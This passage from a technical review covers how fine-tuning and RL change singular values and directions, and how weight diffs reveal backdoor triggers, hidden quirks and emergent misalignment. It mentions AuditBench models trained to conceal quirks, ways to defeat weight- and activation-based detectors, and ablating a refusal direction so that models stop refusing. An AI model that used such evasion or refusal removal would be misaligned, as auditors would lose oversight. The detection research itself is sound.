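A small set of directions can be enough to produce a behavior without being all that the model uses to produce it. For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". With only six pieces switched on, this rose to 90%. But it fell below 0.05% when an optimizer could choose which of the other pieces to switch back on, and how strongly. A search that accounted for such interference kept 150 pieces.

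The decomposition is imperfect. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and using all the pieces without the remainder gives 2.72. Using only the pieces marked as necessary for each token raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search could also still find harmful combinations of "unnecessary" pieces that drastically change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues redirected one piece so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

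This method could also miss very rare behaviors. The team counted a piece as in use only if its average importance exceeded one in a million, so a piece needed on a smaller fraction of tokens than that would not count. The model had no safety training, so the experiment could not locate refusals.

Whether the method works in larger models is uncertain. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to single matrices and asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. With the paper's own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations, the judge was right 62% of the time. Training the older method to reproduce the matrix's own output improved it, so its poor result at this scale may come partly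 from learning mainly through the model's final predictions.

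## Where supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights

Developers add most safety behavior during post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. How well safety behavior survives truncation could therefore depend on which part of the spectrum each method changes.

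Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that supervised fine-tuning alters the principal directions of the pretrained weights, while reinforcement learning (RL) avoids them. They mostly studied RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a math or coding problem is correct. They show convincingly that RL changes the weights very little, but their evidence about which directions it changes is weaker.

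### From a limit on behavior to a limit on rotation

The theory has three parts, and the first concerns how far the model's behavior moves in one training step. RL shifts probability among answers that the model already produces, and popular algorithms also clip the change in each token's probability. The new and old distributions over answers therefore stay close in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a step changes the weights by Δ and the resulting divergence is at most K. For a small step,

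KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ K,

where F is the Fisher information, computed here on the model's own answers. If the curvature is at least μ along every direction the step uses, then

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

The second part of the theory turns this into a limit on rotation. The change to a single matrix can't be larger than Δ, so Weyl's inequality limits how far each singular value moves, and Wedin's theorem limits how far the top k directions turn as a group:

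sin θ ≤ √(2K/μ) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁).

This form omits a correction that matters little when the change is much smaller than the gap. The value of μ matters far more. With K = 0.0001 and a gap of 8, the bound limits the turn to 0.1 degrees if μ is 1. If μ is one millionth, the right-hand side is about 1.8, which is too large to rule out any turn. Zhu and colleagues expect RL to move along directions with low curvature, which is where the bound is weakest. The bound also covers only one step, and a training run has hundreds or thousands. In one of their runs without an explicit KL penalty, the divergence from the original model rose steadily.

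A limit on the size of a weight change doesn't determine its location, so the team uses curvature to explain that. The budget K allows a move of √(2K/λ) along a direction with curvature λ, so the weights can move 100 times as far where the curvature is 0.01 as where it is 100. RL might therefore move the weights along flat directions. These would be off-principal only if the directions with large singular values are also the sharply curved ones, but Merullo and colleagues found that ranking directions by singular value and by curvature can give different orders.

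The third part of the theory explains why many weights appear not to change. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, where neighboring values differ by about 0.4–0.8% of the weight's size, so rounding erases changes smaller than about half that step. In the checkpoints (saved models) that the team examined, RL left 36–92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–19% for supervised fine-tuning. When the team raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity in the updates disappeared.

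### Small rotations and nearly unchanged spectra

The team measured rotation with principal angles. Let the columns of U₀ and U₊ be a matrix's top k output directions before and after training. The singular values of U₀ᵀU₊ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. If the same k directions only mix or trade ranks, every angle is zero. The choice of k matters because all the angles in a square matrix are also zero when k includes every direction. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes the mean angle for a range of k rather than relying on a single cutoff.

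The other measure, normalized spectral shift, compares the full lists of singular values:

‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖.

Zhu and colleagues applied both measures to public checkpoints, including those of Qwen3-8B, which received supervised fine-tuning and then RL. They also studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled by training it on a stronger model's written reasoning, and that other developers then trained with RL for over 3,000 steps. For Qwen3-14B, they compared a supervised model and an RL model with similar math scores. In each case, supervised fine-tuning noticeably rotated the top subspaces and changed the singular values, while RL rotated the subspaces less and left the singular values nearly unchanged.

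The learning rate could explain much of the small rotation without any KL argument. The team's own RL runs used a learning rate of one in a million, with four updates per training step. The Adam optimizer changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so a weight can change by at most about 0.0013 over 320 steps. Random changes of that size to the entries of the earlier 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would have a norm of about 0.16. With a gap of 8 between the two largest singular values, they could turn the top direction by at most about 1.2 degrees. Supervised fine-tuning usually runs at higher learning rates.

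### How many ways a matrix can change

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, measures these changes. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, long RL training changed the vector of singular values by only about 0.01% of its norm. That was about 3% of the size of the total weight change, so the weights moved by roughly 0.3%. The earlier supervised stage changed the singular values 100 to 1,000 times as much.

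However, a small random change to the weights would also leave the singular values nearly unchanged, so a stable spectrum doesn't imply that RL avoids changing them. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can change in nearly 17 million independent directions, but to first order only 4,096 of them, the components uᵢvᵢᵀ of the old matrix, alter a singular value. A small random change would therefore put only 1/4,096 of its squared size, or 1/64 (about 1.6%) of its length, into those directions. The team measured close to 1.6% throughout an RL run on Qwen3-4B.

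To correct for dimension, the team divided the measured share of squared change by the share that a random direction would give, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average ratio for each type of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 under RL and from 89 to 1,364 in the supervised stage. For two 14-billion-parameter models trained from the same base, the average was 1.9 for RL and 873 for supervised distillation.

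Even a random change to the weights would look strongly "off-principal". If we call the top tenth of a square matrix's input and output directions principal, a random change would put 1% of its squared size into links between principal inputs and principal outputs, and 81% into links that involve neither. It would also put only 1% into links between the smallest tenth of the inputs and the smallest tenth of the outputs. Most off-principal directions are in the middle of the spectrum, so an off-principal RL update need not store what the model learns in the smallest components.

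*ISO* also tests whether the small changes in singular values matter. Restoring the original singular values in an RL-trained model while keeping its new directions preserved most of the gains, which is unsurprising because the values had moved by only 0.01%. In a stronger test, the singular values stayed frozen throughout training and only the directions changed. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 47.0% on five math benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for the best ordinary Adam run. In a smaller model, training the singular values as well made almost no difference (29.6% against 29.4%).

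Another of the paper's tests bears more directly on the tail. It compares a vision-language model before and after two stages of RL, keeping only the top 90% of components each time. It then measures how much of the difference between the truncated versions can be reproduced by recombining the original top 90% of directions. In the median matrix, 87% of the difference could not be reproduced this way, so directions had crossed the boundary between the top 90% and the rest. This result may exaggerate the tail's role in learning. Directions just above and below the cut have nearly equal singular values, so they mix easily, and two truncated matrices can differ substantially even if the full matrices barely do.

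### Principal weights are entries, not directions

For its other tests, *The Path Not Taken* uses "principal weights" as a stand-in for sharply curved directions, because measuring curvature over long reasoning answers takes too much compute. It finds these weights by truncating a matrix to rank k and marking the entries with the largest absolute values in the result. Changing the single weight in row i and column j by t changes the link between output direction uₐ and input direction v_b by t·uₐ(i)·v_b(j), for every a and b. Singular vectors typically have nonzero values in every coordinate, so an update that touches only non-principal entries can still rotate the principal directions.

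RL changed principal weights less often than expected by chance and weights with small absolute values more often. Storage precision may partly explain this. A weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.0002–0.0004 before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.001 has to move by only a hundredth of that. Principal weights tend to be large, so they would appear unchanged more often even if training moved every weight equally. Excluding principal weights whose original values were small further reduced the overlap between principal and changed weights, as expected from rounding alone. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of the same size would separate the effect of rounding from any tendency of RL to avoid principal weights.

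Five RL runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model changed weights in quite consistent locations, even though they used different data and algorithms. For a typical pair of runs, the entries that changed in both made up 55–60% of those that changed in either, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changed entries formed stripes along particular rows or columns.

To test whether the pretrained weights cause this pattern, the team scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing what the model computes. In one layer, they rotated the value matrix's outputs and adjusted the output matrix to cancel the rotation. In the other, they did the same and also shuffled the attention heads. After RL, the changed entries in these layers overlapped with those of an unscrambled run only at chance level, while the overlap in untouched layers stayed high.

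This shows that the positions of the changes depend on how the pretrained weights are laid out, but not that singular values or principal directions guide RL's updates. The rotation preserves every singular value and the singular directions on the residual stream's side. Shuffling the heads moves their weights to new positions, so even an identical update to each head would no longer line up with the original run's update. A more informative comparison would reverse the scrambling after training and check whether the two updates match.

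In the masked-training test, RL could change only selected weights in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The scores below are averages over four math benchmarks.

| Entries that training could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small absolute value | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
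| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal entries worked worst, and it moved the model away from its starting behavior more slowly. The gap of about 1.5 points between principal and non-principal entries is modest but probably real, since repeated runs in *ISO* differed by only 0.3–0.4 points, though with another model and other benchmarks. Each mask covers half the weights. Training only the small entries worked better than training only the non-principal ones at both points measured, so an entry's absolute size may matter more than any connection to the spectrum.

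Comparing LoRA with PiSSA, two methods for training low-rank additions to the weights, comes closer to testing whether direction matters. LoRA starts from an addition of zero, while PiSSA starts from the matrix's top singular components and trains those. Under RL, PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. This fits the idea that RL works badly along principal directions. However, PiSSA's factors start large, so the same learning rate probably changes the weights more, which could also cause the collapse.

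### Three pictures of supervised fine-tuning

Studies disagree about how supervised fine-tuning changes the singular values. Si and colleagues found that the largest ones grew in LLaMA3-8B while the rest hardly changed. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) found that post-training multiplied all but the smallest of a matrix's singular values by about the same factor. Jin and colleagues saw almost no change.

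He and Cao mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and DeepSeek's distilled version. The distilled version comes from the same supervised step that *ISO* describes as reshaping the spectrum, and He and Cao's description is compatible with that one. Multiplying a matrix by 0.95 gives a normalized spectral shift of 5% without changing any singular vectors. It also gives the highest possible ratio on the test that corrects for dimension, because only the singular values change. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, could produce this pattern. Dividing out the best-fitting uniform factor before computing the ratio would show how much of the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and RL remains.

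The attention output matrix is an exception in both papers. He and Cao found that in the reasoning models, its scaling factor was higher than those of the other matrices. In the 14-billion-parameter comparison, distillation changed this matrix's singular values by up to 40%, compared with about 1% for most other matrix types.

He and Cao then replaced the singular values of the post-trained models with rescaled values from the base model:

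| Test | Instruction-tuned: before → after | Distilled: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1% → 85.6% | 62.9% → 69.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 65.5% → 61.7% | 32.7% → 41.5% |
| MMLU | 48.0% → 49.5% | 25.0% → 35.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.4% → 26.0% | 7.0% → 9.5% |

The instruction-tuned model lost some accuracy on the harder tests, but neither model's performance collapsed. The distilled model's gains may have little to do with better reasoning, because the tests stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens. That limit cuts off many long chains of reasoning, so a change that shortened the answers would raise the score. *ISO* similarly reports that substituting the RL model's singular values into a supervised 14-billion-parameter model hardly affected performance. Both papers suggest that supervised fine-tuning works mainly by changing the singular directions, even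 where it also changes the singular values substantially.

He and Cao also found that post-training rotates a matrix's input and output directions in nearly the same way, and they consider this coordinated rotation the core of post-training. When they combined the new input directions with the old output directions in the attention layers, the model produced gibberish and scored 0%. When they applied the input side's rotation to the old output directions, the instruction-tuned model recovered to 84.5% on GSM8K.

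A small weight change would produce matched rotations anyway. If directions with similar singular values mix while W barely changes, the input and output sides have to mix in the same way, because otherwise W would change a lot. The breakdown after swapping singular vectors between models is also hard to interpret. An SVD fixes each pair uᵢ and vᵢ only up to a shared sign, so combining uᵢ from one model with vᵢ from the other can reverse the sign of that component. Unless the signs are aligned first, the swap could break a model that training had hardly changed.

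*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same card game, reports that supervised fine-tuning and RL turned directions by the same amount. For the first layer's up matrix, the principal angles began at 25–30 degrees and rose toward 90. The paper interprets this as smaller turns at the top of the spectrum than in the tail, but principal angles are sorted from smallest to largest, so their order does not indicate singular rank.

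The size of the angles is also suspicious. In a Llama model of this kind, the matrix's output directions span 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would have principal angles from about 25 to 90 degrees. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have replaced the matrix's entire output space while leaving its singular values almost untouched, so the comparison probably contains an error and isn't good evidence that the two methods turn directions equally.

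The paper's restoration experiment avoids this problem. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced the Llama model's success under changed card rules from a peak of 17.5% to 9.0%, and RL raised it to 15.4%. Restoring the earlier directions for the top 20% of singular values recovered 70–80% of performance under those rules. In the later paper, restoring the last 1,024 directions also helped, so the damage wasn't confined to one end of the spectrum.

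### What could explain the disagreement

| Source | Training | Model | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Supervised, commonsense questions | LLaMA3-8B | Largest grew |
| He and Cao | Supervised, instructions or long reasoning | Mainly Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Nearly uniform scaling |
| Jin and colleagues | Supervised, then RL, on reasoning tasks | 11B LLaMA, 7B Qwen | Changed by at most about 0.005 |
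| Borodin and colleagues | Continued pretraining | OLMo 2, 1B to 13B | Almost unchanged |
| *ISO* | RL on reasoning | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Changed by about 0.01% |

Some of the conflict may come from how the researchers plotted their data. Si and colleagues compared the singular values directly, whereas He and Cao divided each new value by the old one. If every value grows by 2%, a value of 20 rises by 0.4 and a value of 0.5 rises by 0.01, so on a linear scale only the largest values would seem to have grown. This can't explain why the top directions in LLaMA3-8B became nearly perpendicular to the original ones, but that might have happened because directions swapped ranks. Measuring the principal angles between the top group of directions before and after training would settle whether they did.

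The amount and type of training also differ. Learning one card game is a much narrower task than learning to write long chains of reasoning, and it may need a much smaller weight change. In experiments by Borodin and colleagues, the spectra barely changed during continued pretraining on 10 to 50 billion tokens. Continued pretraining uses the same objective as supervised fine-tuning, predicting the next token of a given text, so a stable spectrum doesn't require RL. The learning rate started at the low value where pretraining had ended and then fell to zero, so the size of the updates may matter more than whether the model learns from rewards or examples.

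A stable spectrum doesn't imply a simple weight change either. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, removing the smallest 30% of the components of ΔW reduced math accuracy by about a tenth. The 7-billion-parameter model could lose 50% without measurable harm, and the 13-billion-parameter model could lose 70%. The changes were unevenly distributed among attention heads. Undoing up to 60% of the head updates caused no significant loss, and undoing about 15% of them improved the 7-billion-parameter model's math accuracy by up to 4%. For some learned behaviors, the choice of head may matter as much as singular rank.

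### Preference-tuned models

The checkpoints closest to safety training are two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO. Both methods use pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. *The Path Not Taken* reports the same pattern in both checkpoints: nearly unchanged spectra, small rotations of the top subspaces, and changes concentrated outside the principal weights. It also reports this pattern in RL-trained agents that search the web, use tools or write software.

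The theory doesn't fully explain why preference tuning behaves this way. Its first part assumes that the model learns from answers it has just generated, but DPO and SimPO can train on a fixed set of pairs. SimPO also has no reference model to keep the trained model close to the original. Small updates would explain the result in both cases.

These checkpoints don't show where refusal is in the spectrum, because the training mainly targeted instruction following and Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already refuse harmful requests before it began. If safety training makes a similarly small change with no special relation to the spectrum, the earlier random-matrix calculation suggests that truncation would weaken the change gradually instead of removing it all at once at some cutoff. A model that is only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply could still start complying after this weakening,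 even though refusal was not concentrated in the smallest components.

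## Reading behaviors from singular vectors

Most of the experiments so far remove, swap or restore large groups of singular directions. A finer test examines one direction at a time to see whether it corresponds to a behavior a person would recognize. Directions in the weights themselves often suggest groups of words, but rarely a behavior. In the weight change ΔW, a behavior deliberately added by fine-tuning often appears among the first few directions, even if the model rarely shows it.

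### Singular vectors as lists of words

The output directions of W_O and W_down lie in the residual stream, so one can multiply them by the unembedding matrix as if they were final activations. This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction promotes. In 2022, interpretability researchers found that most of the leading singular vectors in GPT-2 models gave recognizable groups of words this way, while random matrices gave none. For example, one vector in a late attention head had words about fire at one end of its token ranking and words about ice at the other.

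Other researchers raised several objections. Directions with nearly equal singular values mix easily, although the values in these attention heads turned out to be reasonably well separated. An SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, while a model may use many more. Decomposing a simple table of which words occur in which documents also produces similar word groups, so a coherent group doesn't prove that the model processes meaning along that direction. Removing the fire vector made the word "fire" less likely where the prompt called for it, but removing a single vector rarely changed the model's overall behavior.

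In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) read the unembedding matrices of three newer open models in a similar way. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction favored punctuation and common function words, and a later one favored software terms. In Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent group was English words in pre-nineteenth-century spellings, with the long s that looks like an f. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions favored Korean characters.

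Miyashita concludes that historical documents had a dominant influence on this part of Gemma. But the SVD of an unembedding counts every token equally, no matter how rarely the model uses it. A set of rare tokens with similar vectors can therefore produce a large singular value while having little effect on what the model writes.

The paper also compares models before and after instruction tuning. Some directions in Qwen favored words that Miyashita considered too inappropriate to print, and these directions were still there after tuning. The tuning may still have worked, since a model can keep the ability to produce a word and learn in other layers not to use it. Other directions in Qwen seemed to switch from brackets to words in several languages. This could be a real change, or the two lists may come from opposite ends of the same direction, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary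 and the analysis lists only one end of each.

### Why a rare behavior can come first in ΔW

A fine-tuned behavior is much easier to find in ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. For one token, a step of gradient descent changes a weight matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that training on a single input x therefore gives a ΔW of rank one, regardless of the number of steps.

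Suppose 100 training examples contain a secret trigger phrase, and each contributes an update of size 1 along the same input and output directions, so that together they produce a singular value of 100. Another 10,000 examples also contribute updates of size 1, but in unrelated random directions of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The largest singular value of their sum is less than 4. The trigger appears in only 1% of the examples but dominates ΔW because its updates add up along the same directions.

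*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly ΔW, the weight change from fine-tuning, acts on each token in small language models. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Much of what stands out in ΔW may therefore reflect the original model rather than the new training.

A component that comes first in ΔW can be far down the spectrum of W. For example, suppose W is the random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix from earlier, whose singular values run from about 0 to 2.56, plus two large components with strengths of 20 and 12. Fine-tuning then adds a trigger component of strength 0.5 and a random change of norm 0.05.

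In ΔW, the trigger component is about ten times as strong as the next one. In W, about three quarters of the singular values are larger than 0.5, and the largest is 40 times that. The trigger component is well below the 1.28 it would need to form an outlier, so it has no singular value of its own in W and is spread over many existing directions. But when an input lies along the component's input direction, the component still contributes about 25 times as much as the random weights to the output along its output direction.

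Even in ΔW, the trigger component holds only about 9% of the energy, because the random change is spread over thousands of weaker components. Its rank among the components of ΔW also doesn't predict what truncating W would do. Keeping the top half of W's components would preserve roughly nine tenths of the trigger's effect, by the earlier calculation for weak additions.

### Monitoring activations along the top directions

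Zhong and Raghunathan use the top directions of ΔW to monitor a model whose training data they don't have. For each layer, they compute ΔW for W_O and W_down and keep the top 20 output directions of each. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. If a new input produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, the method flags the input and widens that range.

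The false-alarm rate depends on how many conversations are used to set the ranges. If n − 1 conversations set them, the next ordinary conversation has at most a 2/n chance of falling outside a given range, so with t ranges the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For Llama 2 7B, the method uses 2,320 ranges, which cover the first 29 of the model's 32 layers and are separate for the user's text and the model's. With 45,000 conversations, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 10%.

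The actual rates were much lower. An unusual conversation probably breaks several records at once, and the method also ignores records broken by a very small margin.

The first four rows below cover models trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. The other rows cover models trained to "unlearn" a topic. The false-alarm rates are for ordinary conversations.

| Model | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
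|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, four types of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, any of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
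| Unlearned harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

On the models with poisoned reinforcement learning, BEAT, an existing detection method that doesn't use the model's internals, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

The second row is an exception to the high detection rates. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", since ordinary conversations containing them would have widened the ranges. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the share of prompts flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words explain only part of the problem.

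Training data also mattered. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on lower-quality data, often wrote incoherently, and the method flagged only 56% and 73% of their triggered answers on two of the three trigger types. The near-perfect results may therefore depend on how cleanly the fine-tuning installed the behavior.

The low rate for hazardous biology and hacking probably has a different cause. Unlike a secret code word, which hardly ever occurs in normal conversations, these topics overlap with neighboring ones, and ordinary science questions may already push the activations far along the same directions. Slightly narrowing the recorded ranges raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 8.5%.

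With these narrower ranges, they also subtracted the part of the activations along each flagged direction. This raised accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 31% to 56%, compared with 64% before unlearning, so the directions causally affect the behavior. The same intervention did not restore the model's knowledge of Harry Potter. When asked about a giant spider from the books, the model named the right series but gave the wrong author and said the spider came from an invented planet.

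The useful direction isn't always the first. In one model trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked twelfth of 4,096 in its matrix. For that model, ΔW covered all the training since the base model, including the training that made it an assistant, so changes unrelated to the trigger could rank higher.

### What the top directions show in public models

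Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on the same million conversations and collected those with the most extreme values along each direction. GPT-5.1 then described in at most ten words what ten conversations from each end had in common.

Some descriptions named recognizable behaviors. Refusals came up in 5.5% of them for Llama, 5.4% for Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. Emojis came up 26 times for Qwen but once or twice for the other two. The team then gave the models 50 prompts that suited an emoji. Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit had correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but it had not revealed the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

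Most directions were harder to name. Between 47% and 67% of the descriptions contained the word "multilingual", often in phrases such as "multilingual chats" cut off mid-word. When the team removed the ten-word limit for one of Llama's leading directions, the description covered Chinese political theory, programming, Japanese grammar and the First World War. So even among the top 20 directions of ΔW, many don't correspond to a single behavior, at least not one that shows up in ordinary conversations.

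The number of directions for a topic didn't match its share of the training data. In OLMo's public fine-tuning data, political content made up 2–4% of the examples, but no description mentioned it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three descriptions. This fits the idea that consistent updates matter more than frequent ones. However, Midjourney also appeared in the descriptions for Qwen and Llama, so it may be common in the conversations used for the audit.

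### Checking against harmless fine-tuning

Researchers can also turn a direction into words without running the fine-tuned model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five kinds of hidden behavior, such as mentioning whales whenever a code appears in the prompt. They read the top four output directions of ΔW for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, then combined the results across layers.

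Multiplying the directions by the unembedding ranked a whale-related word 28th among about 72,500 candidates. This method doesn't account for how later layers change a direction. The team corrected for that by estimating, for each layer, how changes there affect the final activations on average. "Whale" then ranked first, and a word naming the hidden behavior ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. An auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, but "whale" would be easy to notice because the rest of the list was mostly words like "the" and "for".

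For each hidden behavior, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Whale words did not rank high in the control. But refusal words ranked high both in a model that stopped refusing when the prompt contained a trigger and in that model's control. Their high rank was therefore evidence that the fine-tuning had involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, earlier methods for comparing models had not been tested against such controls.

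Auditors have also used ΔW to make a model reveal its own hidden behavior. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that each have one hidden quirk and were further trained not to admit it. In one experiment, auditors kept only the largest component of each ΔW and questioned the resulting model. An AI investigator then made ten guesses about each model's quirk, and one of them was correct for 85–98% of the models that had learned their quirk from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was 18–38%.

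The auditors suggest that the largest component holds the quirk and the smaller ones hold the training to conceal it. This is plausible, but the models trained on documents had confessed more readily before the concealment training, so weakening that training's effect in any way might have had the same result. Shrinking all of ΔW by a constant factor would be a useful comparison. In a separate model trained to exploit 52 known biases of a reward model, the largest component alone revealed none of the biases, while the top two or three revealed three.

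### The base model and other requirements

All these methods need the weights from before fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the singular vectors of W alone, and detection ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others. The reason may be that a weak addition, like the trigger component of strength 0.5 in the example, forms no outlier in W.

Monitoring can't reveal a behavior until an input triggers it, so an audit can find the behavior only if the conversations studied include such an input. Reading directions as words doesn't require a triggering input, but it works best when the behavior has a characteristic vocabulary. Both approaches examine only the matrices that write to the residual stream, although fine-tuning can also change the matrices that read from it.

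A behavior's mechanism may be somewhere other than where its trace is found. Khilar identified words from trigger phrases by examining weights in the early layers of small models. When Khilar restored those weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. People who know about these methods can also hide a behavior from them. Petrowitsch and colleagues found ways to defeat methods that compare weights and other ways to defeat methods that compare activations or outputs, and no single method withstood both.

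### New directions from low-rank adapters

Whether a behavior also becomes visible in W depends partly on the training method. LoRA freezes the original matrix and trains an addition

ΔW = (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the scale. ΔW then has at most r nonzero singular values, and r is often between 1 and 64.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the top ten singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original matrix. It calls a fine-tuned vector an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every original vector is below a chosen threshold. LLaMA2-7B had many intruder dimensions after LoRA training with ranks up to 256, but a version trained on math with rank 2,048 had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any.

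This can happen even when the total size of the weight change is the same. Suppose Σσᵢ² for ΔW is 25 in both cases. If ΔW has rank one, its only singular value is 5, which produces an outlier at 5.33 in the random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. If the same total is spread randomly over the whole matrix, the largest singular value of ΔW is only about 0.16, and by Weyl's inequality no singular value of W can move by more than that. Full fine-tuning isn't completely random, but it can spread its changes over many directions, which a rank-one adapter can't do.

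The original singular vectors of a square matrix span the whole space, so an intruder dimension has to be a combination of many of them.

Truncating W would keep most intruders of this kind, because they have large singular values. A rare behavior trained with LoRA might therefore survive compression better than the same behavior trained by full fine-tuning. But the behavior may not depend on the intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of high-ranking intruders, the models got much better at predicting text like their original training data, while accuracy on the new task hardly fell. Much of each intruder's strength apparently damaged old abilities more than it supported the new one.

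### One component can make a model broadly misaligned

In some experiments, a single component has been enough to change a model's behavior on a wide range of questions. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in 2025 with a rank-one adapter. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

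*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with one rank-one adapter trained on bad financial advice. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly during training, at about the point where misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn when they first trained on bad advice, but not in later rounds of good and bad advice. A few good examples at first seemed to cure the model permanently, but that result largely disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths.

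Because the adapter has rank one, the misalignment had to be in the first component of ΔW. The experiment shows that one component is enough, but not that training without the rank limit would use only one. The limit might even encourage broad misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models trained to write insecure code, the rate of misalignment fell steadily as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64. Among coherent prose answers, it fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. The paper suggests that a larger adapter can learn the narrow skill separately, while a small one has to rely on a general disposition the model already has.

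*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives evidence for such a disposition. It identifies a small set of activation directions that four unrelated domains share and that exist in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. A direction can therefore be new to the singular vectors of W and still act on something the model already represented. Editing the weights after training did not remove the disposition in any basis the paper tried.

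## Refusal and the directions that carry it

Refusal is one of the few safety behaviors that researchers have traced to a specific direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction on which refusal largely depended. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

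This supports the first part of the hypothesis, that a few directions carry the behavior, but does not settle the second, because the matrices that write along the refusal direction could do so with large components, small ones or a mixture.

### One direction or several

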